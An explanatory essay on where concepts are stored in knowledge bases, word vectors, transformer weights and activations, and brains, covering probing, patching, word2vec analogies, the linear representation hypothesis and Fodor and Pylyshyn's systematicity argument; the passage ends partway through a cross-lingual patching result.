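# Where concepts are stored: symbols, vectors, weights and transformations in transformers and in brains

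## What it means to ask where a concept is stored

A concept is a unit of thought, such as *bird* or *capital city*, that a thinker can apply to many things and use again in new thoughts. People use concepts to sort things into categories and to make inferences about them. In *Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of someone who recognises an animal as a bird and can then draw on what they know about birds to expect it to fly off. Concepts also combine. On an influential view, a person who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can replace either of them with anyone else they have a concept of.

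People have long disagreed about what a concept consists of. On the classical account, a concept is a definition, such as "unmarried man" for bachelor. Few definitions hold up under scrutiny, and they don't explain why people find apples more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to call them fruit. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that concepts are instead prototypes, sets of properties that members of a category usually have. On a third account, people compare a new object with a few remembered exemplars, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one. Many psychologists now think people use both prototypes and exemplars, along with small theories about what causes what. Some philosophers deny that concepts are representations in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two alternatives, that concepts are abilities or that they are abstract objects.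 If they are abstract objects, they have no location, so the question of where they are stored does not arise. If they are abilities, the question becomes what in the system makes those abilities possible.

Shea separates a concept from the information attached to it. One of his examples of such information is the statement "Paris is the capital of France", which a person can access through their concept of Paris. Other information may exist only as a disposition to infer. For example, anyone who thinks of something as a whale is disposed to think of it as a mammal. A statement could be stored in one place as a record, but a disposition has to lie in whatever produces the next thought. Separating concepts from information also means that finding where a system stores the fact about Paris is not quite the same as finding where it stores *Paris* or *capital*.

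Asking where a concept is stored combines three questions: what persists while the system is idle, what is active while it answers, and what process leads from the first to the second. In a filing cabinet, the sheet a clerk reads is the same sheet that lay in the drawer, and the process is a search. In a neural network, what persists is different from what is active. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a memory in which each item is a pattern of activity over a set of simple units, and patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The network can re-create a pattern when part of it appears, because learning has changed the strengths of the connections between units. Every connection helps to hold many patterns, so no item has a separate location. There is also no sharp line between recall and plausible reconstruction, because a pattern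 may be stable either because the network learned that item or only because of the way it learned others.

A system can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in at least four ways. A knowledge base stores it as symbols, with a token for Paris, a token for France and a link labelled "capital of". Replacing "Paris" with "X17" throughout would change nothing, because the meaning comes from the links and the rules that operate on them. A system could instead represent Paris and France as vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates, and store the fact in the relation between the two vectors. The fact could also be stored in weights, the numbers set by training that determine how strongly parts of a network affect each other, so that activity representing "the capital of France" produces activity representing Paris. Finally, "capital of" could be a transformation,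 a function that turns the vector for France into the vector for Paris and the vector for Italy into the vector for Rome. One proposal calls this kind of operation a "transforming concept".

These answers can overlap. Multiplying by a weight matrix is a transformation, so weights and transformations may be two descriptions of the same numbers. Hinton and colleagues also saw distributed patterns as one way to build symbolic schemes, such as semantic networks, out of parallel hardware, and they warned against treating the two as rivals.

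### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way to put concepts into a network is to give each one its own unit, which Hinton and colleagues called a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Four units that are either on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference.

| Concept | Local code, units 1 to 4 | Distributed code, units 1 to 4 |
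| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Rome | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| France | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Italy | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

Four on-off units can form sixteen patterns, but the local code uses only four of them, one for each concept. If unit 1 fails, the local code can no longer represent Paris, while the three remaining units in the distributed code still distinguish all four concepts. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that this resistance to damage is a standard advantage of spreading a concept over many units.

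A distributed code also helps a network generalise. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the units active for *chimpanzee* change. Many of those units are also active for *gorilla*, so the network becomes somewhat more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. In a local code, the change affects only the chimpanzee unit, unless some extra process spreads activity between similar concepts. The overlap in a distributed code is harmful when the facts are unrelated, an effect called interference.

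Plaut and McClelland argue in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that a code is local or distributed only relative to a given set of entities. Their example is a model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, since each word switches on several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. The distributed code in the table can also look local, because unit 1 is on for the two cities and unit 3 for the two French items. Unit 1 is a local code for *city* and one part of a distributed code for *Paris*. Any claim that a single unit "stands for" a concept therefore depends on which concepts the researcher had in mind.

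### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given the text "The capital of France is", a trained model should predict "Paris" as a likely next word. The model makes this prediction at the last position, so the token to trace through the network is "is".

First the model's tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an ID number from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in some small models). The token is still a symbol at this point. The model then looks up the token's embedding vector, a list of 768 numbers in a small model and several thousand in larger ones. The embedding vector for "is" is the same in every sentence and contains nothing about France, so context has to come from the other tokens.

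It comes through attention. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and each attention layer contains several attention heads working side by side. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe one head's work in three parts. From the current token's vector the head computes a query. From each token available to it, the head computes a key, which the query can match, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares $a_j$ that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

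$$r = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

One more multiplication by a weight matrix produces the attention update, the vector that the head contributes for this token. If most of a head's attention weight is on "France", its update carries information about France to the position of "is". Some brain studies call this vector a "transformation", although it is the output of a function, not the function itself.

The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. These layers contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In each one, a weight matrix expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, the activations of the layer's neurons. A non-linear function suppresses the weak activations, and a second matrix returns the list to the vector's original length. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example in which one neuron responds to the Golden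 Gate Bridge and a large outgoing weight from it activates "in San Francisco". Similarly, a neuron that responds to "capital" and "France" together could add something that favours "Paris". Real concepts seldom correspond to single neurons, so researchers more often look for a direction, a fixed combination of activations that tracks one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons because their directions overlap.

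Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state $h$ of a token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where the two added terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward layer. The hidden state for a word thus comes to depend on its surroundings: Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out that "play" has different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (the step written LN) and multiplies it by a final matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

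$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

"Paris" gets a high probability if the direction of the final hidden state for "is" matches the row for "Paris" much more closely than it matches the other rows.

The embedding vectors, the attention and feed-forward matrices and $W_U$ are weights, which stay unchanged on disk when nobody is using the model. Queries, keys, values, attention shares, neuron activations and hidden states are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input and which disappear when processing ends. The word "vector" can therefore refer to a stored embedding or to a temporary hidden state. Beckmann and Queloz argue that when a concept is found in hidden states, the activations show that the model has the concept, but the weights dispose the model to produce those activations.

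### Firing and synapses

Brains have a corresponding distinction. Nerve cells fire, sending brief electrical pulses that affect other nerve cells through connections called synapses, which differ in strength. Firing corresponds to activation and synaptic strength to weights. Plaut and McClelland argue that a pattern of firing is the brain's current interpretation of an input, and that the knowledge that determines which pattern will occur is in the connections. Whether the pattern is local or distributed doesn't determine whether the knowledge is. In their reading model, reading "time" activates several letter units as well as a word unit, but the knowledge that "time" is a word depends on the connections of that one word unit, so removing the unit removes that knowledge.

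The correspondence between network models and brains is loose. Plaut and McClelland note that standard network models leave out, among other things, the separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells and the geometry of the branches on which a nerve cell receives its inputs. All the evidence from brains is also limited by a practical difference, which is that researchers can read every weight of an open language model but not the synaptic strengths of a living human cortex. Electrodes and scanners measure activity or its side effects, and brain damage destroys nerve cells and synapses together.

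### What decoding and intervention can show

Decoding means predicting a concept from activity. A researcher collects hidden states or firing patterns for many inputs and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell which inputs involved France. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains information about France. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of the information in language networks' activations.

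But a system can contain information without using it. Plaut and McClelland observe that the retina contains all the relevant information about an object in view but cannot recognise the object on its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from brains and language models. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

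An intervention changes activity, weights or tissue to measure the effect on behaviour. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes from the hidden states the information that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the main result from this method, that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters for the task. The paper also notes that such tests require the deletion to be complete and to leave unrelated information alone.

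Probing and patching can give opposite results, so relying on probes alone can lead researchers to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both methods to vision transformers that count objects in images. Patching overwrites part of the network's activity with activity from another run. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.

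Interventions can also mislead about where a concept is stored. Cutting the optic nerve abolishes sight, but the nerve doesn't store the concept of a chair. Hu and colleagues describe a subtler case in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region immediately disrupts singing, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit, so the sudden silencing must have disturbed downstream circuits. The absence of an effect can mislead too. When researchers disable attention heads in a transformer, later parts sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. In mice, one half of a motor-planning area can restore the other half's activity after a brief silencing, but if experimenters silence both halves, the activity does not recover before the planning period ends.

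For this reason, Hu and colleagues want researchers to state in advance what operation a part performs, and to derive from that what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. If a certain matrix stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, altering the matrix should change the answer to "What is the capital of France?" and to paraphrases of it, but not the answers to questions about the capital of Italy or the language of France.

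## A knowledge base: concepts as symbols

A knowledge base is a list of statements in a fixed format, together with a program that answers questions from them. It is the easiest form of storage to inspect, because each concept has its own token and anyone can read the file. A very small one might hold four entries and a rule:

```
capital_of(Paris, France)
capital_of(Rome, Italy)
located_in(France, Europe)
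located_in(Italy, Europe)

if capital_of(x, y) and located_in(y, z), then located_in(x, z)
```

No entry gives the continent that Paris is in. To find it, the rule interpreter, the program that applies rules, sets x to Paris and looks for an entry that begins "capital_of(Paris". It finds one and sets y to France. It then finds an entry that begins "located_in(France" and sets z to Europe. Both conditions of the rule now hold, so the interpreter adds a new entry, located_in(Paris, Europe). The entries and the rule remain stored while the program is idle, but the values of x, y and z exist only while it works out the answer.

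The program works the same way if the programmer changes "Paris" to "X17", or replaces all the names with codes, as long as each name always gets the same code and no two names share one.

| | Original | Renamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | capital_of(Paris, France) | R1(X17, X4) |
| Entry | located_in(France, Europe) | R2(X4, X9) |
| Rule | if capital_of(x, y) and located_in(y, z), then located_in(x, z) | if R1(x, y) and R2(y, z), then R2(x, z) |
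| New entry | located_in(Paris, Europe) | R2(X17, X9) |

The interpreter goes through the same steps and reaches the same result in code. For any one-to-one renaming $\pi$, any knowledge base $K$ and any statement $\varphi$,

$$K \vdash \varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi(K) \vdash \pi(\varphi)$$

where $\vdash$ means that the statement on the right follows from the entries and rules on the left. A partial renaming is different. If the programmer changes "France" to "X4" in the entry about Paris but not in the entry about Europe, the interpreter can no longer match the two and never gets to Europe. All that matters about a token is where else in the entries and the rule it occurs.

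The rule is also a string of symbols, but something has to carry it out. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 in a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds a third: if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion, and Achilles could go on adding premises forever. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), apply the same reasoning to computers and conclude that some of a machine's functions "must be wired in". A designer can even wire in the whole program, leaving only the data as explicit symbols. The machine would then follow the rule about capitals without having it written in the file.

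Some people would no longer call the rule symbolic in that case. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, requires the rules of a symbol system to be tokens too. A thermostat that turns on the furnace below 70 degrees behaves in accordance with a rule but doesn't follow one, because no rule is written inside it. Harnad concedes in a footnote that this requirement may be too strong and may lead to a regress like the tortoise's. On either definition, the interpreter is a process, not a symbol, so even a knowledge base does not store all its knowledge about capitals in tokens.

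### Wikidata and WordNet

Wikidata, the free knowledge base that supplies many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, identifies items and properties by arbitrary codes. Wikimedia Enterprise, which provides commercial access to it, describes each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, with a Q-number for every item and a P-number for every property. "Douglas Adams is a human" becomes Q42 P31 Q5. In sparqlmodel's *Wikidata excerpt*, Paris is Q90, France is Q142, and the property P17, "country", links them. The word "Paris" is only a label on Q90, and labels need not be unique. EncycloReader cites two items labelled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer (Q303) and one for his self-titled album (Q610926).

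Wikidata now has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, but this is not a count of concepts. The Signpost (2026) reports that about a third of the items describe scholarly articles, and these items are now separate from the main graph.

WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, is closer to an inventory of concepts. It groups words that share a meaning into synonym sets and connects the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Version 3.0 has 117,659 sets for 155,287 different words and phrases, according to openSUSE's *wnstats*. Its designers also wanted it to be consistent with theories of human memory from the late 1960s, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

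### A network of symbols as a model of memory

One of those theories began as a computer program by Ross Quillian, which stored the meanings of words as a semantic network, a set of nodes joined by labelled links. The psychologist Allan Collins wondered whether human memory had the same form. In their network, *canary* has an "is a" link to *bird*, and *bird* has one to *animal*. To save space, the network stores a property only once, at the highest node where it generally applies. "Can sing" belongs to *canary*, "can fly" to *bird* and "has skin" to *animal*.

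This arrangement predicts that people take longer to confirm a fact when they have to follow more links to reach it. A person can confirm that a canary can sing from the *canary* node alone, but has to follow one link to confirm that it can fly and two to confirm that it has skin. In 1969 Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged such sentences true or false. The average time rose from about 1.3 seconds for singing to almost 1.5 seconds for skin, or roughly 75 milliseconds for each extra link.

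Later experiments showed that the number of links predicted response times poorly. As with apples and plums, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are one link from *bird*. They also confirm that a dog is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a mammal, although *mammal* lies between *dog* and *animal* in the hierarchy. Carol Conrad found in 1972 that the time to verify a property depended mainly on how often people mention it when they describe the thing, not on its distance in the network. When other researchers asked people to name a member of a category, people named a bird as quickly as an animal, although a search from the top of the hierarchy would have to pass through *animal* to reach *bird*.

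In 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised the theory by giving links different strengths and letting activation spread along them, so that *robin* could have a stronger connection to *bird* than *ostrich* has. The revised network fits the typicality results mostly because of these strengths, since an "is a" link without a strength is the same for a robin as for an ostrich.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

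The case for symbols in the mind does not depend on any particular network of links. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system, a device that stores and manipulates symbol structures, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor set out in 1975, holds that people think in an inner language whose complex expressions contain simpler ones. The thought that Paris is the capital of France would contain symbols for Paris, for France and for the relation between them, and its meaning would depend on what those symbols mean and how they are arranged. Mental processes would respond to the arrangement, as the rule interpreter responds to the form of an entry.

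By the late 1980s, connectionists were proposing that cognition works instead through networks like the distributed memories Hinton and colleagues described. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against this as a theory of thought. They noted that both sides believed minds have internal states that represent the world, but disagreed about whether those states have parts that also represent. In a symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", so one rule can extract the first half of any expression of that form. In a network, activity in a node labelled "A and B" may cause activity in a node labelled "A", but the labels are only for the reader, and no part of the first node means A. Spreading the node over many units doesn't change this, because a fragment of a distributed pattern need not mean anything by itself.

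Fodor and Pylyshyn then pointed to features of thought that seem to require such parts. One is that thought is productive. A person with a finite brain can in principle think an unlimited number of different thoughts, which is possible if thoughts are combinations of reusable symbols. Connectionists doubted that thought is unlimited, since people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory and noted that people easily follow the nested clauses of "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But they did not want their case to rest on an idealisation about what people can think in principle, so they moved to a weaker premise.

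That premise is systematicity, the pattern in Shea's example of Anji and Bryce. A traveller who has memorised a phrase book may know a foreign sentence but not the same sentence with its subject and object swapped, whereas a native speaker who knows one always knows the other. If the thoughts that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji consist of the same three symbols in different orders, anyone who can think one can think the other. Inference is systematic too. People who can conclude "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store".

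A network can represent both "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji", but it can just as easily represent one without the other. Its designer could add a node for the second whenever there is a node for the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this stipulates the pairing without explaining it, because nothing in the architecture makes the nodes come in pairs. So connectionists cannot explain why thought is systematic if their networks have no representations with meaningful parts. If the networks do have such representations, along with operations sensitive to their structure, then they implement a symbol system, and the theory of thought is still the symbolic one.

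### What graded patterns explain

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already often tried to build structured representations in networks. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, for instance, combine vectors for roles with vectors for whatever fills them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call such a network an implementation of symbols, but that matters less if its patterns also explain things that symbols do not.

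In Smolensky's example, subtracting the representation of a can without coffee from that of a can with coffee leaves a representation of coffee. Doing the same with a man or a tree should leave something different, presumably a hot drink for the man and berries on a branch for the tree. On this view, *coffee* is represented by a family of similar patterns that vary with context, rather than by a single token that reappears unchanged in every thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" expresses the same relation each time, and nobody had defined a kind of similarity that would guarantee it.

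Their answer is convincing for relations such as "slower than" and "capital of", on which people can build chains of reasoning. It is less convincing for typicality, such as why a robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a symbolic system can also produce graded behaviour, for example if the rule interpreter chooses rules probabilistically. This makes symbols compatible with typicality but doesn't explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had required their opponents to explain why minds are systematic, not just to show that networks can be. By the same standard, a symbolic theory should explain why some birds are better examples than others, but a bare token for *bird* gives no reason to expect this. In a distributed code, the difference arises because the pattern for a robin overlaps more with the patterns for other birds than the pattern for an ostrich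 does.

Wikidata's operator has similarly added embedding vectors of its entries for use with language models, heise online reports in *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. The reason is practical, since the codes Q90 (Paris) and Q84 (London) don't show that the two cities are alike.

### The symbol grounding problem

A further objection is that even a symbol system that reasons perfectly doesn't determine what its symbols refer to. Swapping "Paris" with "Rome" and "France" with "Italy" throughout the four-entry knowledge base gives the same four entries in a different order, so nothing in the file determines which token stands for Paris. More entries, such as Wikidata's population of 2,103,778 for Paris, would distinguish the two cities' tokens, but "population" is also a token whose meaning depends on other tokens.

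The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad calls it, is to explain how the meanings of symbols can belong to the system itself and not just to the people who read them. He compares the system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the learner cannot read. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. The usual reply is that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad responds that finding the right way to connect them is most of the problem of explaining cognition.

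Harnad's own proposal adds two kinds of representation that are not symbols. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them, a system can judge how alike two horses look. But icons blend into one another, so a system can't use them to tell whether an animal is a horse or a mule. That requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from the things they might be confused with. Harnad suggests that a connectionist network could learn these features from examples and feedback. The symbol "horse" then names the category that these features pick out, and new symbols can be grounded by defining them in terms of symbols that already are. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra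 on first sight.

Perception would thus determine the meanings that the links leave open. If one token were connected to a detector for the Eiffel Tower and another to a detector for the Colosseum, swapping Paris and Rome would change the system. Harnad requires such grounding only for models of the mind. An automated dictionary works without grounded symbols because its readers supply the meanings, and the same is true of Wikidata.

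The proposal suits *horse* better than *capital*. Capitals don't share a look that distinguishes them from other cities, so a system would have to define the concept through symbols such as *city* and *government*, and *government* has no characteristic look either. Harnad's definition of *zebra* uses only two concepts, both recognizable by sight. The meaning of *capital* would still depend mostly on links between symbols, and several more definitions would separate it from anything a system could perceive.

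## Word vectors: concepts as points and directions

Written text contains many of the links that a concept like *capital* depends on, because people write "Paris" near "France" and "capital" near "government". Word2vec, a program from Google, uses these patterns to give each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program adjusts the numbers until they predict which words occur near each other. Unlike Wikidata's codes, the vectors for Paris and London show that the two cities are alike.

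### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

One version of the program, skip-gram, goes through a large body of text word by word. Each word $w$ has two vectors: $v_w$, which the program uses when $w$ is the current word, and $u_w$, which it uses when $w$ is a neighbour of another word. When the program reaches "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of France", it tries to predict the words within a few places of it. The probability it gives to a neighbour $c$ is

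$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_x \exp(u_x \cdot v_w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the neighbours that really occur, so it increases the dot product of $v_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{France}}$.

The sum takes a long time to compute for a large vocabulary, such as the 692,000 words in one experiment by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They replaced the prediction with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real neighbour $c$, the program draws $k$ random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$ and maximises

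$$\log \sigma(u_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_{n_i} \cdot v_w)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term grows as the vectors for "Paris" and "France" come into line. The others grow as "Paris" and random words such as "spoon" point away from each other. With a large training text, two to five random words per neighbour are enough.

The vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" become similar because both words occur near words like "mayor" and "airport", so training pulls them towards the same neighbour vectors. This happens without anyone labelling the two words as cities. The underlying idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, is that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Schüle traces it to work by Harris in 1954.

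Training leaves a table with one vector for each word. The numbers in the table are weights, and using a word means looking up its row. The word's stored and active forms are therefore the same list of numbers, as with the sheet in the filing cabinet.

### Paris minus France plus Italy

Suppose that the vectors had only two numbers each, with France at (2, 1), Paris at (2, 4), Italy at (5, 1.2) and Rome at (5, 4.1). These coordinates are invented. Subtracting France from Paris gives the offset (0, 3), and adding this offset to Italy gives

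$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy} = (2, 4) - (2, 1) + (5, 1.2) = (5, 4.2)$$

The nearest word is Rome, 0.1 away. Here the offset works as the relation "capital of", because it leads from a country to its capital.

Mikolov and colleagues tested real vectors with almost 20,000 questions of this kind, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Only the exact expected word counted as correct. Their best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on six billion words, gave the right answer to 66% of the questions about things like capitals and currencies and 65% of those about grammar. Some errors are easy to understand, as when a smaller set of vectors, given that Japan goes with sushi, matched Germany with bratwurst but France with tapas.

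The table has a row for the word "capital" but none for the relation "capital of". A researcher has to work out the relation by subtracting one row from another, which the program never does in training. But adding the row for "capital" to the row for a country can have a similar effect. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding the vectors for "Germany" and "capital" gives a vector close to the one for "Berlin", and the formula for $p(c \mid w)$ explains why. Adding two word vectors adds their dot products with any possible neighbour, and because the formula takes exponentials, adding dot products multiplies probabilities (apart from a constant factor). The sum therefore gives high probability to neighbours that are likely for both "Germany" and "capital", and those are the neighbours of "Berlin".

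### A flaw in the analogy test

These scores depend on a rule that the answer can't be one of the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) dropped this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was almost always one of those three. In 93% of cases it was the third, which would be Italy for Paris − France + Italy.

The rule can produce a correct answer even when the two pairs share no direction. Suppose Rome were at (8, 1.2) instead. The offset from Italy to Rome would be (3, 0), at right angles to the offset from France to Paris. The word nearest to (5, 4.2) would be Italy, 3 units away. With the three input words excluded, the answer would still be Rome, as long as no other word was closer.

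Linzen tested how much of the score simpler methods could reach. Ignoring the first two words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third gave the right plural for 70% of nouns. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%. He also reversed the questions. For common capitals, the offset method found the country from the capital 90% of the time but the capital from the country only 53% of the time, although the two offsets differ only in sign.

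Vectors may encode a relation even if the test for it is flawed. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, examined the test and the vectors separately. They first confirmed the problem with the test on a larger set of analogies, where allowing the input words as answers cut word2vec's score on grammatical endings from 69% to 10%. The score on encyclopedic facts, which include capitals and animal sounds, stayed at about 20%, possibly because some of these pairs share an answer, which the rule excluding input words makes unavailable.

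Their own measure compares the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. This comparison is needed because countries tend to lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. If the regions are far apart, the offset from any country to any capital points roughly the same way, even if the pair is wrong. A score of 0.5 means that true offsets are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 means that they are always more parallel. Word2vec scored 0.85 for grammatical endings but only 0.56 for encyclopedic facts. For these facts, its vectors contain some information about which items belong together, but most of the parallelism comes from the positions of whole categories.

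### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have applied the idea of meaningful directions to the hidden states of much larger networks. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as directions in its activity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives an exact version. Take pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that are alike except that one concept changes from value $a$ to value $b$, for example from male to female. The network represents the concept as a direction if there is one vector $v$ such that, for every such pair,

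$$h(x') - h(x) = \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the network's vector for an input and $\alpha$ is a number that may differ between pairs. This asks for more than a successful linear probe, which only has to find boundaries between the values. The change from one value to another could point in a different direction for each pair and the probe would still work.

The days of the week are a case where the stronger condition fails. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies showing that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days in a circle, and the months too. A linear probe can tell apart seven days evenly spaced on a circle, but "the next day" can't be a fixed offset. Adding the same vector $v$ seven times should lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v = 0$. That makes $v$ zero, and Monday and Tuesday would be the same point.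 A rotation of about 51 degrees does move each day to the next. Other researchers have found numbers arranged on a spiral, and one recurrent network stores a token's position in nested layers like an onion's.

Such cases show that networks do not represent all concepts as directions. Networks may still represent some concepts this way, but Lee and colleagues object that this weaker claim is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always exclude the latest counterexample. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a set of inputs, and whether it is about information that a linear map can recover or information that the model uses.

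How well a linear probe detects a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The layer also matters. Experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, although the mathematical arguments for linear directions apply to the last layer, and no one has yet explained why.

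### Separating meaning from spelling

A hidden state contains much besides a word's meaning. For "boat", it may include the first letter and the rhyme with "coat". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this extra information interferes with analogies and tested this on Meta's language model Llama-2-7b. They used attention heads that David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University had identified earlier.

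*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. The researchers gave the model a random string of tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and then began to repeat the string. They patched the output of one head at a time into a run without the first copy of the string and word. They patched at the position just before "w" and measured the effect on the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word, and they called such heads concept induction heads. They also found token induction heads, which copy text exactly, using a similar test with random tokens that measured the effect on only the next token.

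Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the token heads disabled, it could no longer copy nonsense, and it sometimes paraphrased a sentence when asked to copy it.

For the analogy tests, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used only the weights of these heads. If $V$ is the matrix that produces a head's values and $O$ the one that produces its attention update, the product $OV$ determines what the head takes from any token it attends to. Adding up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads gives a single matrix,

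$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} O V$$

Feucht and colleagues ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for places, and multiplied the word's hidden state by $L$. With untransformed hidden states, the nearest word to sums such as Athens − Greece + China was the right capital in 47% of cases. Multiplying by $L$ raised this to 80%, about as high as the model's own accuracy when its prompt included five examples. For spelling analogies such as *code* to *coding*, they report that the matrix from the token heads raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

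This test is stricter than the original in that it allows the input words as answers, and the method's wrong answers were often input words. It is also easier, because the candidates were only the words in the same task, not a whole vocabulary. *Opposite* fails for a similar reason to days of the week. If the offset $v$ from "possible" to "impossible" also led from "impossible" to "possible", then $v = -v$, so $v$ would have to be zero.

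Researchers can find a relation's offset directly in word2vec's stored vectors, but in Llama-2-7b much of the regularity appears only after a learned matrix has filtered the hidden state. The researchers did the arithmetic outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama-2-7b itself subtracts Greece from Athens.

### The same concept in different languages

If hidden states represent meaning separately from spelling, they might also represent it separately from language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this in Llama 2 7B with two translation prompts. The first was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the first prompt's last token into the same position in the second prompt, one layer at a time.

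| Layer of the patch | Answer to the second prompt |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

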